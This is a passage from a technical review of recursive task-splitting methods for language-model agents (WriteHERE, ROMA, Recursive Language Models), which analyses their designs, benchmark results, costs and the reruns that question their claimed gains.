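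These extra tests show how much the scores depend on the judge. The researchers graded them with Prometheus 2, which gave STORM with GPT-4o 4.69 for depth, compared with 4.30 from o1-preview. That difference is almost as large as WriteHERE's lead over STORM in the main table. It doesn't cancel the lead, because o1-preview graded both systems, but another judge might have found a smaller one.

This matters for the objection to ADaPT. WriteHERE combines retrieval with reasoning, and its reports scored well, but it is still unclear whether it needs separate types to do so. The comparison also provides little information about how much computation WriteHERE needs. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that recursive splitting takes more computation than a single prompt, and suggest giving the simpler subtasks to smaller models.

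### Does every subtask have one type?

The rules only work if the planner can assign each subtask a single type, and many tasks are hard to divide this way. For example, in the earlier question about the roller coaster Lost Gravity, the second search depends on the company's name, which comes from the first. WriteHERE's planner could plan this as a search, a reasoning step, a second search and a second reasoning step, as long as it can tell in advance that two searches will be enough.

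Often the searches can't be listed beforehand, because each one depends on what the last one turned up. Suppose the report on buses has to explain why a neighbouring town cancelled its electric fleet. In its minutes, the council blames a supplier. The supplier's website mentions a battery recall, and the recall notice leads to a test laboratory.

Xiong and colleagues answer that a subtask's main purpose decides its type. Finding out why the town cancelled its fleet mainly means gathering information, so it counts as retrieval even though it takes some thought. WriteHERE's own search uses a ReAct-style agent that reads and thinks as it goes, sending up to four queries and collecting at most 20 results. A second agent ranks the results and keeps the best four, and a third extracts what is relevant. Choosing the next query and judging relevance both take reasoning, but WriteHERE does them inside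 a task labelled retrieval.

The definition still holds in a way, because the search's only lasting effect is to add information to memory. But the type then describes a subtask's purpose and little of the thinking it requires. The search agent, rather than the planner, now has to handle the difficulty of mixing retrieval with reasoning, and it does so much as ReAct did in 2022. Four queries might be just enough for the story of the cancelled buses, but a longer series of searches would need another retrieval task.

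A wrong guess about the purpose can cause problems because the type also determines which agent does the work. If the planner labels a task as reasoning but identifies a missing fact before the work starts, it can add a search when it splits the task. If the gap only appears while the reasoning agent is working, that agent can't search and must leave the gap or guess. Writing tasks have the same problem, probably more often, since people frequently notice that an argument doesn't hold only when they try to write it down.

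Some tasks fit none of the three types well. For example, running a program to calculate the cost of 40 buses over 12 years changes only the system's memory, as reasoning does, but the answer comes from outside the model, as in retrieval. *ROMA* (2026), which generalizes WriteHERE's approach, keeps the three types and adds a fourth for code.

### Later systems and fixed types

Some later report-writing systems separate the kinds of work more strictly than WriteHERE. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), one agent collects material in files until it judges the collection complete. A second agent then writes the report without web tools, using those files as its only source of facts. This makes claims easier to trace to their sources, but the second agent can't search for anything it finds missing. Because reports written in one go tended to read like lists of facts, this agent makes an outline and then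 writes one section per session, checking each section before it counts as complete. WriteHERE's stopping rule has no comparable check.

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) goes the other way and treats writing as a form of reasoning. The agent drafts some text, uses the draft to decide what needs more work, and then deepens that part of the plan. *AgentCPM-Report* argues that fixing a plan before writing limits how much insight a report can contain, because some ideas appear only during drafting. With a model of just 8 billion parameters, the system matched or beat leading commercial services, including one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of research tasks. Its gains were largest in the grade for insight. This is some evidence against putting thinking and writing in separate subtasks, but the model was also specially trained to interleave them, so interleaving alone doesn't explain the gains.

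WriteHERE can plan new sections in response to earlier ones, but its plan has no step for going back to repair a finished passage. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) groups it with methods that mainly improve the text or the local writing plan, and the cabin story shows what can go wrong when a system doesn't manage the document as a whole. *CogGen* (2026) describes a recursive report writer that can restructure the entire document while it works, which would have given it a chance to remove one of the narrator's two awakenings. On WildSeek topics, CogGen's reports scored higher than reference reports from Gemini Deep Research.

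Other systems use more specific types than these three. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organizes the available tools into a hierarchy of capabilities, and the agent splits tasks along it. A subtask's type depends on what a group of tools can do, so adding a tool can create a new type. The method's largest gain in success rate on complex tasks was 40 percentage points over the alternatives.

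In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the planner waits for the results a subtask needs before splitting it. In one example, the system first identifies a set of authors, and the planner then directs the next search at those people. WriteHERE's suspended state serves the same purpose. When a plan fails, HTN-Orchestrate keeps its findings and uses them to build a different plan for the original task, which it can do a limited number of times. If it runs out of budget, it reports which requirements it could not meet, whereas WriteHERE's scheduler would mark the last task as finished.

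Other systems have no fixed task types. The main agent in *DynaFlow* (2026) creates the roles, instructions and order of work for each question. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent can start a copy of itself with any goal and specify what sort of answer the copy should return. For the bus report, such an agent could ask for "the reason the neighbouring town cancelled its fleet, with evidence" without labelling the task as retrieval or reasoning. The copy would search and reason in whatever order the evidence required.

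A long report can also be divided by subject instead of by type of work. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that plans a shared agenda, gives the sections to parallel researchers, each with its own context, and then has an editor assemble the report. This system did better than a version in which one researcher followed the same agenda but wrote the entire report in a single context. The result supports giving each section its own context, but it isn't evidence for or against separating retrieval from reasoning, because each researcher still does both.

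## ROMA: deciding before the attempt whether to split

WriteHERE decides whether a task is atomic before attempting it. ROMA (Recursive Open Meta-Agents), which researchers at Sentient and four American universities described in February 2026, extends this approach from writing to any kind of task and gives the decision to a separate component, the *Atomizer*. ROMA therefore depends heavily on how well a model can predict what another model call will be able to do.

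### The control loop

The *ROMA* paper defines four operators. For a task t, they are:

| Operator | Component | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| is_atomic(t) | Atomizer | true or false |
| plan(t) | Planner | S(t), a graph of subtasks |
| execute(t) | Executor | yₜ, the result of the task |
| aggregate({yₛ : s in S(t)}) | Aggregator | the result of the parent task |

The controller combines them in a short recursive procedure:

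1. Ask the Atomizer whether the task is atomic.
2. If it is, run the Executor and return its result.
3. If it isn't, ask the Planner for subtasks.
4. Call this same procedure on each subtask.
5. Give the results to the Aggregator and return what it writes.

The graph in step 3 shows which subtasks need the results of others. It has no loops, so at least one unfinished subtask is always ready to start. The controller can run independent subtasks at the same time. The Planner is meant to produce subtasks that don't overlap and together cover the whole task.

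The procedure as printed has no depth limit, so it ends only when the Atomizer has classified every remaining task as atomic. ADaPT, by contrast, has a depth limit that stops the process regardless of the models' outputs.

### A question with two lookups

Suppose someone asks how old a league's highest-scoring player is. ROMA's developers use these two lookups as an example of dependent subtasks, because nobody can look up the age before finding the name. The procedure could go like this:

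1. The Atomizer judges that the question is not atomic.
2. The Planner writes two search subtasks, "identify the highest-scoring player" and "retrieve their age", and marks the second as depending on the first.
3. The controller starts the procedure again for the first subtask. The Atomizer judges it atomic, and the Executor finds the name.
4. The controller does the same for the second subtask, now with the name available, and the Executor finds the age.
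5. The Aggregator combines the two results into an answer.

This takes seven calls: three to the Atomizer, one to the Planner, two to the Executor and one to the Aggregator. If the Planner does not mark the dependency, both searches start at the same time and the second has no name to look up.

If the Atomizer had classified the whole question as atomic, two calls would have been enough. The single Executor might well have succeeded, because ROMA's search Executor is a ReAct agent that can take up to six steps, so it could find the name and then search for the age. To classify the question correctly, the Atomizer has to predict what this agent can do in six steps, which can't be determined from the wording of the question.

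### Types that choose the executor

ROMA takes the three task types from WriteHERE, calls them *search*, *think* and *write*, and adds *code* for running programs. The type restricts how WriteHERE's planner may split a task, but in ROMA it only determines which Executor does an atomic task, and therefore the prompt, the working method and possibly the model. The Atomizer is supposed to decide whether a task is atomic regardless of its type, so a designer can add a type without writing new rules for splitting it.

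The separation is less clean in practice. The one Atomizer prompt that the paper prints in full is tuned for fiction. Under this prompt, a task is atomic only if exactly one of the think, search and write Executors can produce the final result in one pass. The Atomizer therefore has to consider task types, since a task that needs both searching and writing can't be atomic.

The published configuration also lets the Executors mix kinds of work. The think Executor has a web search tool and up to twelve steps, so unlike WriteHERE's reasoning agent, it can look up a fact it finds missing while reasoning. But ROMA's write Executor has only file tools, so it can't fill a gap it finds while drafting. The configuration has no code Executor, so it doesn't test the fourth type.

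### When the verdict is wrong

If the Atomizer wrongly labels a hard task atomic, one Executor gets the whole task, and the controller accepts whatever the Executor returns. If the Atomizer wrongly labels an easy task non-atomic, the Planner creates needless subtasks, each of which adds calls and another chance of error. The printed procedure has no step that corrects either mistake. Unlike in ADaPT, a failed attempt never sends a task back to the Planner.

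The invented example from the section on ADaPT can be adapted to compare the two approaches. Suppose 40% of tasks are easy enough that the Executor always completes them directly, and it always fails at the other 60%. Splitting succeeds with probability 0.512 on either kind. If the Atomizer gives the right verdict with probability q, the overall success rate is

0.4 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.512] + 0.6 × q × 0.512

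The first term covers the easy tasks, including those the system splits needlessly. The second covers the hard tasks it correctly splits. For ADaPT, which attempts each task before splitting it and detects a failure with probability r, the rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × r × 0.512, as before.

| Probability of a correct judgement (q or r) | Deciding first | Trying first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 65% |
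| 0.6 | 51% | 58% |

Trying first does better with equally accurate judgement because it completes every easy task. An Atomizer that is right less than about 61% of the time does worse here than a system that splits everything, which succeeds 51.2% of the time. The example puts deciding first at a disadvantage, since splitting an easy task would usually succeed more often than splitting a hard one. It also leaves out the drawbacks of trying first, which wastes an attempt on every hard task and may leave something to clean up.

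Deciding first also uses many tokens. When ROMA wrote long stories, the Atomizer read an average of 17,710 tokens per chapter and wrote 130. Its input was about a quarter of the total, and five times that of the Executor that wrote the prose.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on whether models are better at predicting failure or at noticing it. The paper doesn't measure how often the Atomizer is right. It also doesn't compare ROMA with a version that always splits down to a fixed depth, which would show whether the Atomizer's decisions improve the results.

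### Foreseeing failure and noticing it

Kaddour and colleagues made nearly the right comparison in their study of coding agents. Besides the reviews of finished work, they had an agent estimate the chance of success before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run or change it. They then measured how often a successful task got a higher estimate than a failed one. Random guessing would give 50%.

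| Model | Estimate before the attempt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 51% |

Estimates made beforehand were slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. A plausible-looking solution may mislead the reviewer. In one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the right name for a browser setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy but wrong solution and estimated 82%.

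This somewhat supports deciding first, at least when the executor's work is hard to check, but neither judgement was good. Gemini's estimates beforehand averaged 99%, so an Atomizer that relied on them would hardly ever split anything. Tracking confidence during an attempt didn't help much either. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, but by about as much when it succeeded as when it failed.

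More capable models aren't necessarily better at predicting which tasks they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, most models predicted this better than chance, but only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Experience made some models more cautious but no better at telling which tasks they could do. In the experiment, each model was offered a series of nine coding tasks, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure, with tasks chosen so that it could do about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models that became more cautious, learned to turn down about half of the tasks and made more money. An Atomizer with a record of past failures might likewise split more often without getting better at choosing which tasks to split.

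Asking a model may also be the wrong method. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The classifier used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question, from just before it starts to answer. On mathematics problems, with GPT-OSS-20B set to reason briefly, the classifier ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong in 78% of pairs. With the model set to reason at length, this fell to 64%, though a more complex classifier reached 76%.

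Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the problems people find hard are not always the ones a model finds hard, and that this gap grew as the model reasoned for longer. This is a problem for an Atomizer whose prompt describes task complexity in human terms. Their classifier avoids it, but training the classifier requires many past attempts by the same model and access to the model's internals.

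At the other extreme, a predictor can be a fixed formula. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EffGen*, describe a system for small models that scores each request from 0 to 10 before starting work:

C(q) = 0.15 f₁ + 0.25 f₂ + 0.20 f₃ + 0.20 f₄ + 0.20 f₅

The five factors are the request's length, how many things it asks for, the range of subjects, the tools it seems to need and the depth of reasoning its wording suggests. The system splits a request if its score is at least 7. Computing the score takes about 34 millionths of a second, compared with 3.6 seconds for ROMA's Atomizer in the story-writing test.

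Srivastava and colleagues report that this reduced the computation wasted on wrongly routed requests by 23%, compared with discovering a request's complexity only while working on it. But the formula can miss a chain of lookups that isn't obvious from the wording. "How old is the league's highest-scoring player?" gets 0.3 for length, 0.5 for asking one thing and 1.0 for the word "how". Unless other words suggest a subject or a tool, the total is 1.8, far below the threshold. A long list of easy, unrelated requests could score much higher.

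Other evidence suggests that trying first loses little compared with deciding in advance. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, studied a related decision without splitting: when to use a large model instead of a small one. Using recorded attempts at 466 software problems, they simulated a system that tried the small model first and restarted with the large one after a failure or timeout. This saved 16.4% of the computing time without lowering accuracy. A system that knew each problem's difficulty in advance saved 17.9%.

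An Atomizer would not have such labels, so real predictions would probably save less. But the labels were people's estimates of how long a repair would take, and labels based on the small model's own abilities might have saved more. The large model also started each problem afresh, whereas ADaPT's subtasks inherit what the failed attempt left behind. A time limit detects an agent that gets stuck, but not one that quickly submits a wrong answer.

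Other systems avoid making a single yes-or-no decision at the start. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) describes a method that chooses among several ways of splitting a task based on the task's features, to balance cost against performance. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a trained research agent decides at every step whether to search for something itself or delegate the search, based on the evidence so far. A verifier checks each subagent's report and sends poor ones back for more work. For the question about the player, this agent can search directly first and delegate only if the search proves difficult.

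### Tests on search questions

ROMA's developers tested it on three sets of factual questions. SEAL-0 questions have conflicting evidence on the web, FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and SimpleQA questions require a single fact. ROMA used GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, in every role. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ROMA and, for comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher, an agent trained for this kind of work.

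| Test | Questions | GLM-4.6 with search | Kimi-Researcher | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | 111 | 14.5 | 36.0 | 45.9 |
| FRAMES | 824 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

ROMA beats its base model by 31.4 points on SEAL-0 but by only 2 points on SimpleQA. This is what we would expect if splitting helps mainly when a question has several parts or requires comparing conflicting sources. The gap between ROMA and its base model on SEAL-0 is much too large to be chance, but ROMA's lead over Kimi-Researcher on the same benchmark is only 11 questions, which chance could plausibly explain.

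It is less clear how much of the gain comes from splitting. ROMA's Planner, search Executor and think Executor could all search the web through GPT-5-mini, a second language model. GPT-5-mini may have helped find, select and interpret evidence, and the paper doesn't specify whether the GLM-4.6 baseline used the same tool. A fairer baseline would be a single GLM-4.6 agent with this search tool and as many steps as ROMA used in total. It would also be useful to compare ROMA with GPT-5-mini answering the questions alone.

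The developers think ROMA does well on SEAL-0 because it examines conflicting evidence in separate subtasks before the Aggregator compares the findings, but they didn't test this by removing the Aggregator or the recursion. They also conclude from SimpleQA that the framework adds no overhead on simple questions, but that test measured accuracy, not overhead. The Atomizer adds a model call to each question even if it correctly judges every one to be atomic. The paper gives no costs for the search tests.

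### Writing stories with tuned prompts

With its default prompts, ROMA did poorly at long-form writing. In EQ-Bench's long-form test, a system writes a story over eight turns of about 1,000 words each, and Claude Sonnet 4 grades it. ROMA scored 71.9 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 73.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard. If ROMA also used V3.1, splitting made the stories slightly worse. But the paper lists ROMA's model as DeepSeek-V3 in the text and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the tables. If ROMA used the older V3, the table has no score for that model alone.

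The score rose to 79.8, equal to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, after the developers applied GEPA+, an automatic method for improving the prompts of ROMA's components. In GEPA+, several models generate edits, a judge model and automatic checks score them, and another model merges the best two. The 79.8 was the best of five runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

The new prompts also contain a lot of ordinary writing advice that a single model could follow, such as showing events through action and ending chapters with a hook. DeepSeek wasn't tested with similarly improved prompts and no splitting, so the gain can't be credited to ROMA's structure. The developers acknowledge that the Claude grader may favour Claude models. The grader may also have favoured the tuned prompts, because the judge that helped select them was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

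Tuning also changed the Atomizer's job. Its new prompt requires planning for any story with several chapters, and for creative writing in general "when in doubt". The Planner's prompt suggests three to five design tasks, then three to eight chapters and a final assembly. For this kind of request, the Atomizer mostly applies a fixed rule instead of predicting what an Executor can do. This resembles Decomposed Prompting, except that models wrote most of the pattern. A fixed rule may be sensible when predictions are poor, but someone would have to tune the prompts again for another kind of work.

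### What aggregation can lose

The Aggregator selects what seems relevant from its subtasks' results, checks it and rewrites it in the form the parent task needs, such as a paragraph or a table. This keeps the context short at every level and lets the system draw on more material than would fit in one model call. In the story-writing test, the Aggregator took in an average of 33,476 tokens per chapter, some of them instructions, and wrote 1,220.

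Selection can go wrong because the Aggregator has to choose what to keep before the tasks above it have used the result. In the example of the highest-scoring player, one source might count only league matches and another all competitions, so they might name different players. If a lower Aggregator keeps one name and drops the disagreement, the next search will find the age of what may be the wrong player, and the final answer won't show that the sources disagreed.

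Such losses compound with depth. If each Aggregator keeps any particular fact with probability 0.95, a fact that passes through three of them survives with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. If the answer needs four such facts and the losses are independent, all four survive only about 54% of the time. Splitting a task more finely makes each Executor's job easier, but a deeper tree makes facts more likely to be lost before they reach the final answer.

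The ROMA paper warns that an Aggregator may omit critical evidence or compress results too much, particularly when sources are noisy or contradict each other, as in SEAL-0. It also warns that the Atomizer and Planner can produce redundant branches or miss a subgoal. Redundant branches mostly waste computation, but a missing subgoal is more serious because the Aggregator receives only the results of subtasks that exist. Running branches in parallel can raise the total cost, and the system has to recover when one branch fails.

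AbGen, a test of experiment design, may show a loss of this kind. In each task, a system reads the background and methods of a research paper and proposes an ablation study, which GPT-4.1-mini grades from 1 to 5. The developers ran ROMA on 100 of these tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

| System | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp alone | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.17 | 4.79 |
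| ROMA | 4.91 | 4.64 | 4.62 | 4.93 |

ROMA's proposals were sounder but less faithful to the original research. The ROMA paper attributes the lower faithfulness to the system gradually drifting from the original context as it does more work at greater depth. The drop is small, and the paper doesn't check whether it came from the Aggregator, the Planner's wording of the subtasks or something else.

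ROMA stores intermediate results outside the prompts, where later subtasks can use them, and records every split, result and merge in a trace organized by the task tree. A person can use the trace to find the step where a fact was lost. ROMA can't yet use it to repair its own work, and the paper leaves replanning or rerunning only the failed branches to future research.

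## Recursive Language Models: splitting by writing code

The planners in ADaPT, WriteHERE and ROMA write out every subtask in words, which works for five subtasks but not for five thousand. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from ReCAP's) have the model write a program that creates the subtasks. Alex Zhang first described the idea in an October 2025 blog post, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has made the idea a major research focus. The team published the paper in December and revised it in 2026.

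A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary language model in a scaffold. It takes in text and returns text, like any other model. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session and at first gives the model only a description of it. The model then writes code that searches the input, splits it up and calls a model on the pieces. The input can therefore be far longer than the model's context window.

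### The algorithm

The model that writes the code is called the root. The procedure goes like this:

1. The controller stores the input in a variable and adds a function that calls a language model.
2. It tells the root what the question is, how long the input is and how to get at it.
3. The root writes some code.
4. The controller runs the code. Results that the code saves in variables stay there for later steps.
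5. The controller adds the code to the root's context, with a shortened version of anything the code printed.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the root gives a final answer, either by writing it out or by naming a variable that contains it.

Step 5 keeps the root's context short. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, so if each turn adds 2,000, the root has about 136 turns. It can start any number of sub-calls in each turn.

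An RLM at depth 0 makes no sub-calls. Sub-calls can make further calls only at depth 2 or higher, and they do so from their own Python sessions. At the maximum depth, a request for a new session becomes an ordinary call. This limits the number of levels, as in ADaPT, but not the number of calls at each level.

Many agents can already run code and call other models. Zhang and colleagues point to three differences:

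| | Ordinary agent with a sub-call tool | RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the input is | in the model's context | in a variable |
| How the model answers | it writes out the whole answer | it can name a variable |
| How sub-calls start | the model writes out each request | code can make requests in a loop |

An ordinary agent has to shorten or summarize an input that doesn't fit in its context, and may lose details it needs later. It also can't give an answer longer than the model can write. An RLM can join thousands of partial results in a variable and return them without reading them all.

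People still give the root some guidance, since its prompt contains worked examples of cutting up a text and asking a model about each piece. On OOLONG, one of the tests described below, such examples greatly improved GPT-5's results even when they were unrelated to the task.

### Comparing every pair

Suppose the input is 200 witness statements, and the task is to find every two that contradict each other. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 19,900 to check. The root could write this:

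```python
pairs = []
for i in range(200):
    for j in range(i + 1, 200):
        reply = ask_model("Do these contradict? Answer yes or no.",
                          statements[i], statements[j])
        if reply == "yes":
            pairs.append((i, j))
```

If the model had to write each request itself, even at 20 tokens per request, it would need 398,000 tokens, more than GPT-5's whole context. The loop makes the calls easy to start, but running them one after another would still take five and a half hours at one second per call.

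Zhang and colleagues created a test called OOLONG-Pairs for this sort of problem. The input is a list of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. The model must classify each question by the kind of answer it needs, such as a place or a person, and then list every pair of users that meets some condition. In one task, each user in the pair must have asked at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept.

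In one published run of this task with Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, the root sent the 787 questions to sub-calls in batches of 100, and the sub-calls labeled each question. Ordinary code then found 131 users who met the condition and formed all 8,515 pairs of them.

So about eight calls did all the judging. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input length, but the number of judgements the model has to make grows only in proportion to the length. OOLONG-Pairs therefore tests whether a system can combine labels in code and return a very long answer. It doesn't require thousands of sub-calls, as the witness statements would, because labelling each statement separately doesn't show which statements contradict each other.

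### Search and reasoning in one program

An RLM has no fixed task types. The root can search with a line of code, pass what it finds to a sub-call for interpretation, and use the reply in the next search.

In one example, GPT-5 had to identify the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The input was 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens. The root searched them for words from the question, such as "festival", and for its own guesses, including the Philippine stew dinengdeng. It found a promising article and passed it to a sub-call, which found the winner's name. Two more calls confirmed the name. The run cost 8 cents.

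WriteHERE's planner would have to label each of these steps as retrieval or reasoning and decide how many searches to plan, whereas the root here decides as it goes. The results are also ordinary text and lists, so code can combine them in ways that ADaPT's AND and OR can't.

But the root can choose the wrong kind of work. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of subproblems that depend on each other. They ran the model alone and as an RLM, with and without hints about how to split the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

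| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The plain RLM did very well on chess and logic but worse than GPT-5.2 alone on maths and computer science. The hints instructed the root to leave all the reasoning to sub-calls and not to solve problems itself, either directly or in code. This suggests that the root had been doing work it should have delegated. The hints also instructed it to map out the subproblems and check each answer before using it, so it isn't clear which instruction helped most. The best result depended on people explaining which work the root should do and which it should delegate.

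### The four main tests

The main experiments used four tests:

- **CodeQA:** multiple-choice questions about a collection of program files, with 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens of input.
- **BrowseComp+:** 150 questions that each require facts from several of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens.
- **OOLONG:** 50 questions about how often different kinds of entry occur in a list, with 131,000 tokens.
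- **OOLONG-Pairs:** 20 questions about pairs of users, with 32,000 tokens.

The table shows the scores with GPT-5 and the average cost per question. In the RLM, GPT-5 was the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. The OOLONG-Pairs score is F1, which measures how well the list of pairs matches the correct list.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
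| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| CodeAct with search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 ($0.06) | 0.0 | 40.0 ($0.85) | 28.4 ($1.11) |
| Repeated summarizing | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
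| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

CodeAct is an agent that runs code but has the input in its context, and OpenCode is a coding agent. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp+ because the documents didn't fit. (The paper prints the same cost, with the same spread, for depth 3 on BrowseComp+ and OOLONG, so one of them may be a copying error.)

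Most of the benefit on BrowseComp+ came from moving the text out of the model's context. An RLM without sub-calls already scored 88.0, and OpenCode rose from zero to 94.0 when the researchers put the documents in a file. Each answer depends on only a few documents, so little is left to split once a search has found them.

OOLONG is different because its answers depend on almost every entry in the list. Code can search for words, but it can't tell what kind of answer a question asks for. Without sub-calls, the RLM scored 36.0, worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly. Sub-calls raised its score to 56.0. Deeper recursion made almost no difference, changing the score by two points, or about one question on a 50-question test.

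Recursion helped most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work grows faster than the input. The score rose at every depth, from 43.9 to 76.0, while OpenCode scored 4.8. The reason depths 2 and 3 helped is less clear, because a single sub-call can read the whole 32,000-token input. A sub-call with its own session could label the entries in smaller batches and count them in code, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The gain may not be due to depth alone, because the prompt also changed above depth 1 to explain when to start a full session, and the test had only 20 questions.

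The differences between the CodeQA scores look like chance variation. If the test had 50 questions, as a later rerun did, the scores at the four depths correspond to 29, 31, 33 and 29 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also varied input length from about 8,000 to a million tokens. Above 16,000 tokens, the RLM at depth 1 consistently beat GPT-5 on its own at these kinds of tasks. There is less to gain from using an RLM on short inputs.

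### Depth with a weaker programmer

With Qwen3-Coder as both root and sub-model, more depth didn't reliably help:

| Maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Allowing sub-calls lowered Qwen3-Coder's CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0, and deeper recursion lowered it further. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, and its sub-calls make the same mistakes when they also write code.

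This can't fully explain the results, because the BrowseComp+ score rose by more than 23 points between depths 1 and 2. The average score across the four tests fell only from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3, but there were large changes in both directions that the paper doesn't explain.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that deep recursion can solve much harder problems than recursion of a fixed depth. But the proofs concern what a model could do in principle, and a model that writes faulty code may benefit little from the extra depth.

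### Failures and runaway costs

An RLM stops when the root model signals that it has finished, so, like ADaPT, it can fail when the model misjudges its own success. It can stop too early, for example by returning its plan as the final answer, or continue after it already has an answer.

In the Qwen3-Coder run on pairs of users, the complete list was ready in a variable after the first round of work. The root checked it several times instead of returning it, then rebuilt it from scratch with new sub-calls, five times in all. When the controller finally prompted the root for an answer, it wrote one out itself, and that answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

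Qwen3-Coder also made far too many sub-calls, with hundreds or thousands on some simple tasks where GPT-5 made about ten. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its prompt to put about 200,000 characters into each call. In a run on OOLONG, it still wrote a function that called a model separately for every line. One of its loops covered only the first 1,000 of 3,182 questions, although it had been told not to estimate. It got the right answer anyway, perhaps because the sample was large enough.

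These habits make costs hard to predict. The median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but the average was higher because a few runs were very expensive. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average was $1.10 with a standard deviation of $3.25. Running times also varied widely. The sub-calls ran one after another, and in the slowest runs they took up most of the time. Running them in parallel would make an RLM faster but wouldn't prevent needless calls.

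### Does recursion cause the gains?

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) reran the scaffold with the same two models. They compared RLMs with no sub-calls to RLMs with one level of sub-calls. The table shows their scores beside the original ones.

| Test | Model | Original: without | Original: with | Rerun: without | Rerun: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
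| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| BrowseComp+ | GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| BrowseComp+ | Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 45.7 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, every gain from sub-calls in the original experiment became a loss in the rerun, and every loss became a gain. The ten-point drop for Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA is therefore weak evidence about recursion. Sub-calls helped both models both times only on OOLONG, and GPT-5's gain there shrank from 20 points to 2.5.

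Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of RLMs comes from handling the text with code rather than from recursion. This fits the results on search questions well. But they did not test OOLONG-Pairs or depths above 1, so they left out the case where recursion had helped most.

They also found that RLMs often did worse than the model alone on inputs under 131,000 tokens. RLMs helped more with program files and structured data than with documents and long conversations, where the meaning is spread through the text and a keyword search is less useful.

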